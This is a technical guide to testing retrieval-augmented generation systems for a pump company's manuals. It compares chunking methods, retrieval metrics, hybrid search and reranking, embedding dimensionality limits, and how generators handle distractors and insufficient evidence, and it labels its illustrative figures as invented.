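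Amiri and Bocklitz reached a similar conclusion using 952 questions about 151 chemistry papers. Fixed-length, recursive and section-based splitting all did well, while semantic splitting gave mixed results and was generally slower. The top 1% of their configurations all used chunks of 384 to 512 tokens and the same embedding model. The choice of embedding model mattered more than the splitting method. Their finding that large chunks work better is less certain, because they scored the top ten chunks regardless of length. Ten chunks of 512 tokens contain four times as much text as ten of 128, so they are more likely to include the evidence.

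The benefit of a complex splitting method may depend on the length of the documents. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on two tasks with four embedding models. In the first task, finding the right document in a collection, paragraphs and fixed chunks of 256 tokens did about equally well. LumberChunker, a more complex method, was no better on average, and it processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for paragraph splitting. In the second task, finding a passage within a single book, LumberChunker was the best method with every embedding model. With one model, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.46 for paragraphs and 0.44 for fixed chunks.

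The document-finding result may not apply to the pump company's 200-page manuals. On several of the six collections, late chunking changed the scores for paragraph splitting barely or not at all. This would happen if most documents were a single paragraph, since a document with one chunk has the same embedding with or without late chunking. If so, the good results for paragraph splitting may show only that short texts are best left whole.

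Late chunking usually improved search for documents but worsened search within books, by an average of 4% to 53% depending on the embedding model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it makes all chunks from one document resemble each other. This would help the pump company's system find the right manual but make the right page harder to find, so late chunking seems a poor first choice for long manuals.

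### Headings, tables and the amount of text

Layout matters most where splitting would separate a value from its row or column heading. In *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems*, Türkel, Korkmaz and Bayrak (2026) asked 300 questions about three documents, one mostly tables, one mostly text, and one mixed. They combined three splitting methods with five embedding models and two generators. The table gives the share of correct answers, first across all combinations and then with the best embedding model, multilingual-e5-large.

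| Method | Average chunk length (characters) | All embedding models | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout-aware (Docling) | 3,195 | 74.4% | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 1,019 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| Fixed length | 1,451 | 64.1% | 75.2% |

On questions about tables, layout-aware splitting beat fixed-length splitting by 17 points. On the text-heavy document, the three methods were within 2.1 points of each other. This supports keeping tables whole, but the comparison did not control for the amount of text. Every system gave the generator the same number of chunks, so layout-aware splitting supplied about three times as much text as semantic splitting. Even with the extra text, it was almost tied with semantic splitting under the best embedding model. The significance tests also count each question ten times, once for every pairing of embedding model and generator, which makes the differences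 look more certain than 300 questions justify.

In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) avoided the length problem by allowing every method the same number of tokens of search results. On 951 questions about research papers, splitting at headings retrieved 42.5% of the evidence within 512 tokens, compared with 35.0% for fixed 256-token chunks with a 32-token overlap. Splitting at headings also scored 5.2 points higher than packing whole paragraphs together without regard to headings, and 8.2 points higher than using fixed chunks as long as the typical heading-based chunk, so neither intact paragraphs nor chunk length explains the gain.

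On 235 questions about software documentation, the 256-token chunks scored 2.9 points higher than splitting at headings on a measure of how much of the retrieved text was relevant. The evidence for these questions was often a whole section, so a chunk from anywhere in the right section could score well. On the research papers, late chunking lowered the share of evidence found by 11.4 points, in line with the results on books.

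Splitting contracts at section boundaries may also make the index smaller. *StrucChunk* (2026) reports covering every section of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with 40.3% fewer chunks than recursive splitting. It also adds each chunk's position in the document, such as the chapter and article, to the chunk's text. This could help when many contracts contain nearly identical clauses. In Mangla's experiments, adding the headings to the chunks had no detectable effect, but each search of the research papers covered a single paper, so the headings didn't have to distinguish between documents.

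Advice on whether chunks should overlap is conflicting. Amiri and Bocklitz found that overlap usually made no difference or slightly lowered scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026), which used keyword search on Wikipedia, recommends avoiding overlap. But for Indian government regulations, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found an overlap of 32 tokens better than 0 or 64 at every chunk size. At the best chunk size, 256 tokens, it raised the share of evidence found from about 0.87 to 0.90. A small overlap seems a sensible starting point for fixed-length chunks. Amiri and Bocklitz tested no overlap above 64 tokens, so we can infer little from their results about OpenAI's default of 400.

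### Checking that answers survive

The cheapest test needs no search or language model. The company already knows where the gold evidence for each test question is in the source document, so a short program can check whether at least one chunk contains all of it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used such a check to find answers that were lost because the chunks were too small. The company should run the check on the parsed text the system will use, and list the failures by document type.

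For a rule with an exception, the program should check whether the rule and the exception are each intact and whether one chunk contains both. If they are in separate chunks, the system can answer correctly only if it retrieves both. The program should also check that the chunk, or a heading added to it, names the pump. The seawater sentence can be intact and still be useless because it refers only to "this period".

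This check always favours large chunks, so a system that kept every manual as one chunk would pass it perfectly. The company can use it to reject bad settings, but not to rank the rest, and should also look at the actual chunk lengths. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) measures the share of chunks between 100 and 1,100 tokens, because very long chunks blur the embedding and very short ones waste places in the top-k. Actual lengths can differ from the configured ones. For example, Chen and colleagues describe a bug that put a document's whole first section into its first chunk, even if the section exceeded the limit.

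### Comparing methods at equal length

The pump company could start by comparing three methods: fixed-length chunks with a small overlap, recursive splitting, and splitting at headings with tables kept whole. It should adjust the settings so that all three produce chunks of about the same typical length, such as 400 tokens. For each question, it adds chunks in ranked order until they fill a fixed budget, say 3,000 tokens. Repeated text from overlapping chunks counts towards the budget, so it leaves less room for other text. Once a method looks promising, the company can try it with chunks of 200 and 800 tokens under the same budget.

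Some differences in accuracy will come from where the boundaries happen to fall. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes a test that splits the documents again from a different starting point, for example half a chunk later. The method and chunk size stay the same, but most boundaries move. If this alone changes accuracy by three points, a three-point lead for another method is weak evidence that the method is better.

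The company should compare the generated answers when making its final choice of splitting method, because better retrieval may not improve them. Allamraju, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking It Down*, trained their own semantic splitter on biomedical papers. With one embedding model, it scored 0.36 on a measure of how high the first correct chunk ranks, against 0.0 for fixed-length chunks. Yet the answers generated with each method had the same score for overlap with the reference answers, 18.77 out of 100. The 0.0 is suspicious and may reflect a fault in the scoring, since an ordinary method should find the right text at least occasionally. In Mangla's study, answer scores for all but one of the indexing methods were within 1.5 points of each other, although the generator was a small model and had only 512 tokens to work with.

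The next table shows what the pump company might find with 300 questions. The figures are invented.

| Method | Evidence whole in a chunk | Evidence found within 3,000 tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, 50-token overlap | 94% | 82% | 74% |
| Recursive | 96% | 84% | 75% |
| Headings, tables kept whole | 97% | 87% | 76% |

Suppose the system answers 21 questions correctly only when documents are split at headings, and 15 only when they are split at fixed lengths. By the paired formula, splitting at headings leads by 2 percentage points, give or take 3.9, so there is no reason to prefer it overall. But if 75 of the questions are table lookups, and the system gets 12 of these right only with headings and 2 only with fixed lengths, headings lead by 13 points on table lookups, give or take 9. On the other 225 questions, the counts are 9 and 13, so fixed-length splitting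 could be just as good. The company could then split documents with important tables at their headings and use whichever method is simpler for the rest, provided that the combination also does well on the questions kept for the final test.

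## Testing whether the right passages are retrieved

A chunk that contains the whole answer is useful only if the retriever ranks it among the top k chunks. The pump company can test this without a generator by running each question through the search and comparing the ranked list with the gold evidence.

### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose an agent asks whether the P-40 or the P-45 needs new seals more often. The evidence is in two passages, one for each pump, and the retriever ranks them second and fifth.

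| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@3 | Share of the gold passages that are in the top three | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Recall@5 | Share of the gold passages that are in the top five | 2/2 = 1 |
| Hit at 3 | 1 if the top three include any gold passage, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first gold passage | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| nDCG@5 | Credit for the ranks of all gold passages in the top five, relative to a perfect order | 0.62 |

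nDCG stands for normalized discounted cumulative gain. Each gold passage earns a credit of 1 / log₂(rank + 1), so it counts for less further down the list. Dividing the total by the credit for a perfect list, with the gold passages at ranks 1 and 2, gives the score:

nDCG@5 = (1/log₂3 + 1/log₂6) / (1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3) = 1.018 / 1.631 ≈ 0.62

Some annotators grade how relevant each passage is instead of just marking passages as gold. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) gives the usual formula for graded passages, which replaces the 1 above each logarithm with 2^grade − 1. A fully relevant passage (grade 2) then counts three times as much as a partly relevant one (grade 1) at the same rank.

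The company averages each measure over all its questions. The average of the hits is the hit rate, which can mislead when a question needs several passages. In the example, the top three count as a hit although they contain nothing about one of the pumps. Suppose the company has 60 such questions, and the retriever finds both passages for 30 of them, one passage for 24 and neither for 6. The hit rate is 90% and the average recall is 70%, but the generator gets all the evidence for only 50% of the questions. The company should report this 50% figure for comparisons and multi-document questions. When either passage alone is enough, the hit rate is the right measure because recall is too strict.

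### Why the right passage is missing

The scores show how often the search fails but not why. For each failure, a tester can repeat the search with one thing changed.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different vocabulary | The agent asks about free repairs, and the policy uses the word "warranty". | Ask again in the document's words. |
| Negation | "Which pumps can't run on salt water?" brings up the pumps that can. | Ask the opposite question and compare the lists. |
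| Codes and names | Passages about the P-45 outrank those about the P-40. | Search for the code by keyword alone. |
| Near-duplicates and old versions | Four editions of one policy fill most of the top five. | Count the distinct documents in the list. |
| Filters and permissions | The filter looks for "Norway", but the contract has the tag "NO". | Search without the filter, using a tester's account. |
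| Approximate search | The index skips the region that holds the best chunk. | Compare the question with every chunk. |

Negation is hard for both kinds of search. The two versions of the salt-water question share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be very close, and keyword search gives little weight to a word as common as "not". *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists logical operations among the known weaknesses of embedding search. It also describes how a search for "iced tea" can return documents about black tea, the same problem as confusing two pump models.

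Embedding models may also be persistently bad at finding particular people, places or products, which *With Argus Eyes* (2026) calls blind spots. One way to look for them is to count how often each document appears in the top results over a large set of questions. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) calls this count retrievability and reports that it varies between embedding models for the same questions. The company could generate one question per document, run them all, and list the documents that never appear in the top ten.

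Permission errors can hide a contract from someone who needs it or reveal it to someone who shouldn't see it. The company should therefore run some questions from several accounts and treat any forbidden passage in the results as a serious failure, whether or not the answer uses it. The order of selection and filtering also matters, because if the system selects ten chunks and then removes seven that the agent isn't allowed to see, the generator gets only three.

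Approximate search is the easiest cause to rule out. With 10,000 chunks and 1,000 numbers per embedding, an exact search takes ten million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. The company may not need an approximate index until the archive is much larger.

### Whether an embedding can represent every combination

Some failures may occur because the embedding has too few dimensions, which better training can't fix. An embedding search turns each question into one vector, which determines the k documents it ranks first. If an embedding had only two numbers, the documents would lie on a circle, and the two closest to any question would always be neighbours. With 46 documents, the search could return only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs, regardless of training. More dimensions allow more combinations, but the number is still limited.

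Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a formula. They required that for every possible set of k documents, some question vector scores all k higher than all the other documents, by a gap of at least 2γ. The vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit into d dimensions. For n documents:

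number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 documents, this gives a minimum of 8 dimensions for sets of two, 33 for sets of ten and 233 for sets of 100. Common embeddings have several hundred to a few thousand dimensions, which appears to be more than enough for small sets. But the researchers also adjusted vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair among n documents was retrievable. For 100 documents this took about 18 dimensions, although the formula gives a minimum of 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among 4 million documents, and 4,096 for 250 million.

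They then built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real models. It has 50,000 documents, each listing what one invented person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two correct documents, and the questions cover nearly all the possible pairs of 46 documents. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the study, the best embedding model found 19% of the correct documents in its top 100 results, while BM25 found nearly 90%. Even when the collection contained only those 46 documents, no embedding model found all the correct ones in its top 20.

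Several groups replied that the number of dimensions can't explain these results. S and colleagues pointed to an older theorem showing that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if the gaps between scores can be arbitrarily small, which means five dimensions for LIMIT. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also found that the necessary number depends on k and not on the size of the collection. Tiny gaps are fragile, but Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the number of dimensions needed for even the largest possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. They also found that a different training objective produced working vectors in far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues had mainly used. The estimates of 4 million and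 250 million documents therefore partly reflect the training method.

The result by Wang and colleagues also implies that the largest gap an embedding can guarantee for every set of k documents is about 1/√k, or 0.1 for sets of 100. Weller and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.2, which no embedding of any size could provide, so the original formula's minimum of 233 dimensions for sets of 100 doesn't help in choosing an embedding model.

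If size isn't the obstacle, the difficulty is probably in turning a question into the right vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took the document embeddings of 20 datasets as given and calculated the best possible vector for each question. These vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all the datasets, but the vectors that real models produced rarely found more than 50%. The high ceiling is to be expected, since the calculation used the correct answers and treated each question separately. Stronger evidence of the difficulty is that one model, after additional training on a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, found 98% of the correct documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones.

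The groups disagree about whether training on similar examples solves LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found that it raised recall@10 only to 2.8%, while S and colleagues, who used LIMIT and variants of it, found that it raised recall@10 from about 1% to about 40%. All the groups got much better results from multi-vector models, which keep a vector for each token and match the question's tokens to the document's one by one. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some tasks, single vectors must be exponentially large while multi-vector embeddings can stay fairly small.

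Some evidence suggests that embedding size matters in practice when embeddings are short. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches and attributed 40% of them to too few dimensions. The embeddings had at most 384 dimensions, and hard queries needed 256 while easy ones needed 32. The 40% is uncertain because it is difficult to tell by inspection whether a search failed from a lack of dimensions or from poor training. For the pump company, with 10,000 chunks and a k of about ten, switching to a larger embedding seems unlikely to fix much by itself. The LIMIT researchers told VentureBeat that one warning sign is a system that keeps finding only one of several documents that a question needs. That is worth watching for, but it can also happen because one of the documents uses different words.

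### Keyword, embedding and hybrid search

BM25's success on LIMIT depended on exact matches. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and one embedding model's score fell by 39%. Tang and colleagues recommend hybrid search because keyword and embedding search fail in different cases.

The largest recent comparison, *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026), used 23,088 questions about 7,318 excerpts from financial reports. The excerpts include text and tables, and each question has one correct excerpt. The table gives the share of questions for which the correct excerpt was in the top k results.

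| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.248 | 0.481 | 0.587 | 0.703 |
| BM25 | 0.293 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.735 |
| Hybrid | 0.308 | 0.588 | 0.695 | 0.801 |
| Hybrid, with summaries added to the documents | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| Hybrid, with a reranker | 0.472 | 0.758 | 0.816 | 0.861 |

Keyword search beat embeddings partly because a language model had rewritten the questions to include the company's name, its sector and the year of the report, so that each would have only one correct answer. Real users may leave such details out. Embeddings did better when Tian and colleagues tested real web searches from Natural Questions. With two retrieved documents, their answers scored 0.33 for overlap with the reference using BM25, 0.40 using BM25 with a reranker, and 0.48 using embeddings. Questions from the pump company's technicians and new agents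 differ similarly in how much identifying detail they include.

Hybrid search needs a rule for merging the two rankings. The most common is reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 1 / (c + keyword rank) + 1 / (c + embedding rank)

The constant c is usually 60. Suppose the warranty table ranks 3rd by embeddings but 40th by keywords, and a chunk about pump maintenance ranks 12th in both. The warranty table scores 1/63 + 1/100 = 0.026 and the maintenance chunk scores 1/72 + 1/72 = 0.028, so the less useful chunk comes first. A smaller c gives more weight to a very high rank in one search. With c = 10, the warranty table comes first, with 0.097 against 0.091. In the financial test, changing c from 60 to 10 raised recall@5 from 0.695 to 0.716, and averaging the two searches' scores with equal weight raised it to 0.726. The merging rule is worth testing, especially if hybrid search does worse than embeddings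 or keywords alone.

The gain from adding keyword search to embeddings varies. *PILLAR* (2026) quotes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which adding BM25, a keyword search method, reduced retrieval failures in the top 20 results from 3.7% to 2.9%. In the Warsaw chatbot study, hybrid search, which combines keywords and embeddings, had no visible advantage on students' real questions.

Reranking brought the largest improvement in the financial test, 12 points at k = 5. A reranker helps when the right passage is among the candidates but ranked too low, as often happens with similar manuals or financial reports. Weller and colleagues showed how much a model can gain by reading the question and documents together. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions of the small LIMIT collection at once, it answered every question correctly, while the best embedding model had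 a recall@2 below 60%.

It is less clear how many candidates the reranker needs. Akarsu and colleagues report a recall@5 of 0.458 with 20 candidates, 0.826 with 50 and 0.888 with 100. They say the first figure is low because the right document was often missing from the 20. But their hybrid search put the right document in the top ten for 80% of the questions, so either the reranker ranked many correct documents below the top five or something was wrong with that run. The pump company should test several numbers of candidates itself and check that reranking never does much worse than the original order.

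Changing the question before the search helped less. Searching for passages similar to a hypothetical answer written by a model lowered recall@5 from 0.587 to 0.544, probably because these answers contained wrong figures. The technique may do better with questions that don't depend on exact numbers.

### Rewording the questions

The average score doesn't show whether the search would still work if an agent phrased the question differently. Perçin, Su and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), using two embedding models and two versions of BM25 on general and biomedical questions. They made five variants of every question for each of five changes: a more formal tone, vaguer wording, unnecessary information, and typing errors in 10% or 25% of the words.

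A formal tone made the least difference. Unnecessary information harmed keyword search more than embedding search, presumably because every extra word can match irrelevant passages. Typing errors harmed embedding search more. BM25 can't match a misspelt word but can still match the others, whereas a misspelling may alter the whole embedding. The size of these effects may differ for ordinary users' questions. GPT-4o wrote the variants with unnecessary information, and it expanded an eight-word question about the Cannes film festival to 42 words.

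*RARE* (2025) adds synonyms and grammatical changes to the list. The pump company could ask someone to write three variants of each question, one in a technician's shorthand, one in a customer's words and one with a typing error. The typing error should not be in a model number, because changing "P-40" to "P-45" would make it a question about a different pump.

Suppose the right chunk is in the top ten for 88 of 100 original questions, and for 82, 80 and 75 of the questions in three sets of variants. The average for the variants is only nine points lower, but if all four versions succeed for 66 questions and none succeeds for 7, success depends on the wording for the other 27. The company can read those 27 to see whether to add keyword search, a spelling checker or a list of synonyms. It should compare answers as well, since a new wording can also affect the generator directly. With one pipeline,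 Perçin and colleagues found that changes in answers to general questions correlated more with changes in retrieval than with changes in the generator's response when it had the correct documents. The reverse was true for biomedical questions with vaguer wording or unnecessary information.

### Adding documents and old versions

A small corpus can hide weaknesses in retrieval, as it probably did in the IBM experiments. Suppose each unrelated chunk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of outscoring the right one. In an archive of 10,000 chunks, about one will do so on average, and the right chunk will usually stay in the top ten. In an archive of 100,000, about ten will, and the right chunk will often fall outside the top ten.

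S and colleagues measured this effect by adding a million general web passages to SciFact, a collection of about 5,000 scientific abstracts. Recall@10 fell by roughly 20% with single-vector embeddings, although most of the new passages were unrelated to the questions. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance that an irrelevant document outranks a relevant one falls as embeddings get larger and rises as documents get longer, and multi-vector models are much less vulnerable.

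The company can run its questions on 10%, 30% and 100% of the archive, keeping the documents with gold evidence in all three. If the archive will grow after launch, the company should also test it at the expected size by adding documents. Manuals from the firm it plans to buy would be best. If those aren't available, other makers' pump manuals would be better than random web pages, because they are more likely to be retrieved for the same questions. Before counting a new failure, someone should check that the added documents don't also contain a correct answer.

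Old versions of documents need a separate test because they resemble the current versions more closely than any other documents do. A policy with 12 months of cover and its replacement with 24 may differ in a single number, so their embeddings will be nearly identical and their order in the search results almost arbitrary. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides software that inserts, revises and deletes documents while the system is running. A company can also run the test by hand by adding an earlier version of each of 50 current documents and asking about a fact that changed. The figures in this table are invented.

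| Versions in the top ten | Questions |
|---|---|
| Current only | 21 |
| Both, current first | 12 |
| Both, old first | 11 |
| Old only | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

The hit rate is 88%, since the current version is retrieved for 44 of the 50 questions. But for 27 questions, the generator receives outdated text, with or without the current version. Deleting old versions would solve this for prices, but not always for warranties, because a pump sold in 2021 may still be covered by that year's terms. For warranties, the system needs validity dates in each chunk or a filter on the date of sale. The company should also delete a few documents and confirm that their chunks disappear from both the keyword index and the embedding index.

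### Choosing k from the recall curve

Recall never falls as k grows, and the curve of recall against k shows how much each additional chunk contributes. In the financial test, recall with hybrid search rose by 14 points per added document from k = 1 to k = 3, about 5 from 3 to 5, and 2 from 5 to 10. With the reranker, the gain from 5 to 10 was under one point per document. The top five results with reranking contained the right document slightly more often than the top ten without it (0.816 against 0.801), with half as much text.

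The company can draw this curve up to k = 100 for each type of question. For questions that need several passages, it can plot the share for which all the necessary passages are retrieved. If the curve is low at 10 but high at 100, a reranker will probably help. If it is still low at 100, the cause is more likely to be the wording, filters, parsing or chunks, and raising k further would achieve little.

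The value of k at which the curve flattens is a good starting point, but not the final choice, because answers can get worse as k rises even while recall improves. If the gains become small after eight chunks, for example, the company could run the full system with k at 5, 8 and 12 and choose the value that gives the best answers.

### How well retrieval scores predict answers

Large improvements in retrieval usually improve answers on average. In the financial test, GPT-4.1-mini gave the right number for 25.1% of the questions with BM25, 28.2% with hybrid search and 35.0% with the correct document alone. Most errors remained even with perfect retrieval. But 35.0% is suspiciously low, since the benchmark's creators had measured 72% to 79% with the correct document. The prompts or the scoring may explain the difference.

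The standard scores are much weaker guides for ranking different sets of passages. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that subtracts credit for distractors. Its rank correlation with answer accuracy was 10 points (36%) higher than that of nDCG, which implies correlations of only about 0.38 for the new measure and 0.28 for nDCG. Taking account of the passages' positions in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that a passage's exact rank within the top-k matters less than nDCG implies.

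Retrieval measures based on facts seem to predict answer quality better than those based on whole passages. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), the share of the reference answer's claims that appeared in the retrieved text correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, reached a similar conclusion for long answers that combine many sources. They paired 15 combinations of search method and reranker with four ways of generating a report, and counted how many of the expected facts each report contained. Measures that reward new facts and penalize repetition predicted that count better than measures of relevance did. For example, ten chunks that all repeat the P-40's warranty period would score well on relevance but be little use to an agent who wants a summary of the whole policy.

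The relationship was weaker when the system searched repeatedly, because the model could make up for a poor search by trying another query. For an agentic system, the company should therefore score all the passages the model collects before it answers, as well as the results of each search.

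## Testing what the model does with retrieved passages

If the warranty table is among the retrieved chunks and the answer is still wrong, the generator may have misread the table or relied on another chunk. To find out which, the tester chooses the passages by hand and keeps the questions, prompt and model the same.

### Five sets of passages

| Passages in the prompt | Pump example | What the result shows |
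|---|---|---|
| None | The question about the P-40, alone | What the model knows or guesses |
| Gold evidence only | The warranty table | Whether the model can read and apply the evidence |
| Gold evidence with distractors | The table and nine chunks about other pumps | How much the extra chunks harm the answer |
| Distractors only | Ten chunks about other pumps | Whether the model abstains, or guesses more than it does without passages |
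| Conflicting passages | The old and new policies, or a table with an altered period | Which source the model follows |

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) ran this kind of test on three small models with 1,000 questions. Every prompt with passages had five, so the number of passages couldn't explain the differences. The distractors came from the top of the retriever's rankings, and the pump company should choose its distractors the same way, since random chunks would be too easy to ignore. Adding a version with the gold evidence and nine unrelated chunks would show how much of any loss comes from length alone.

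Here is what the company might find with 200 answerable questions. The figures are invented.

| Passages in the prompt | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Gold evidence only | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Gold evidence and nine distractors | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| Ten distractors | 3% | 71% | 26% |
| The system's own top ten | 76% | 12% | 12% |

The model fails on 7% of the questions even when given only the right evidence, and better retrieval can't fix those failures. Distractors lower accuracy by another 6 points. If the model got 15 questions wrong only with distractors and 3 only without them, the margin of error for this drop is 4 points. The remaining drop of 11 points, from 87% to 76%, is roughly the loss from imperfect retrieval. The difference between the last row and the first is the average utility of retrieval, as Tian and colleagues define it.

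Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, made a similar comparison with questions that need two to four facts from news articles. The models received either all the necessary articles and 20 others, or the results of a search through all 609 articles. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that retrieval limited accuracy more than reading did. The size of the difference in accuracy is uncertain because they used only 50 questions and the two conditions drew on different pools of articles.

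They also asked the models to list the lines that supported each answer, and counted an answer as fully correct only if those lines were right too. In other tests with two relevant passages, this showed that some models cited incomplete evidence. The pump company could also ask for supporting lines on comparison questions, where a model might read the P-40's seal interval but guess the P-45's.

### When the passages are not enough

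Gold labels show whether particular passages are in the prompt, but not whether the prompt as a whole contains enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says that he lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

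The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. An expired policy that gives 12 months of cover for the P-40 is sufficient context, although it leads to the wrong answer. A person or a language model can therefore judge sufficiency without a reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The company could use such a model to sort its wrong answers by whether the prompt contained enough information.

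Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less once they had passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages but on only 18.6% with them. Abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some decline is desirable because many of the passages contained the answer, but the models also tended to answer wrongly when the passages were insufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites Joren and colleagues' finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

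The models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or had a 50% chance of guessing it on a yes/no question. In other cases, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training. Training is much less likely to supply the missing information when the question is about a private contract.

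These models are from 2024, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, compares the model's answers without documents to its answers with documents that lack the answer. These documents lowered scores by 30% to 40%. After the developers trained the model on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

### Whether an instruction to abstain works

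The obvious remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the passages and to say when it can't. The evidence on how well this works looks contradictory. Chen and colleagues gave this instruction to 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including the leading ones of the time, and found that they refused correctly less than half the time on tasks with several documents. Larger models and longer reasoning did not improve the results.

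In Setiawan's test, by contrast, even small models given an explicit instruction answered at most 3% of the questions when all the gold passages were missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) used three-part questions with reference material that covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding a one-sentence instruction reduced this rate to zero, and reduced the rate for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%.

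The difference probably comes from how close the passages came to answering the question. Setiawan removed all the gold evidence, and Mohammadi used short texts with clear gaps. Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place, for example by replacing one of two necessary passages with a distractor. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester made the insufficient prompts.

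Unanswerable test cases are easy to make too obvious. Chen and colleagues measured how often a superficial clue could identify the answerable version in a pair. On one dataset, choosing the version with more passages worked 89% of the time. On another, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage worked 99% of the time when the unanswerable question was about something else, but only 57% when people had written it about the same passage. The pump company should therefore keep the number of passages constant and ask about things that the passages almost cover. For example, it could ask about the P-60's warranty and supply ten chunks about the P-40, or ask for a comparison of two pumps and replace the evidence for one with a chunk about a third.

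The same instruction can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was among the best at abstaining. It still answered 40.7% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient, and it refused 27.0% of those for which the evidence was sufficient. They propose a separate check that judges the passages before the generator runs. The check ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 84% of pairs, compared with 78% for a leading model asked directly. It is accurate enough to trigger a second search, but it can't guarantee that the evidence is complete.

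When the archive covers only part of a question, each part needs its own score. If an agent asks about the P-60's price and warranty, and the archive has only the price, the model should give the price and say that the warranty terms are missing. Mohammadi found that most of the remaining errors after the instruction were overstatements. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but the model answered with a flat "no". Exaggerations like this are hard to score. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with the instruction, one judge model found them in 2% of the covered parts and a stronger one found them in 17%.

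### Position, distractors and length

Many guides still advise putting the best passages at the beginning and end of the prompt. The advice goes back to *Lost in the Middle*, a study by Nelson Liu and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. They gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

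*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of five positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
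| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

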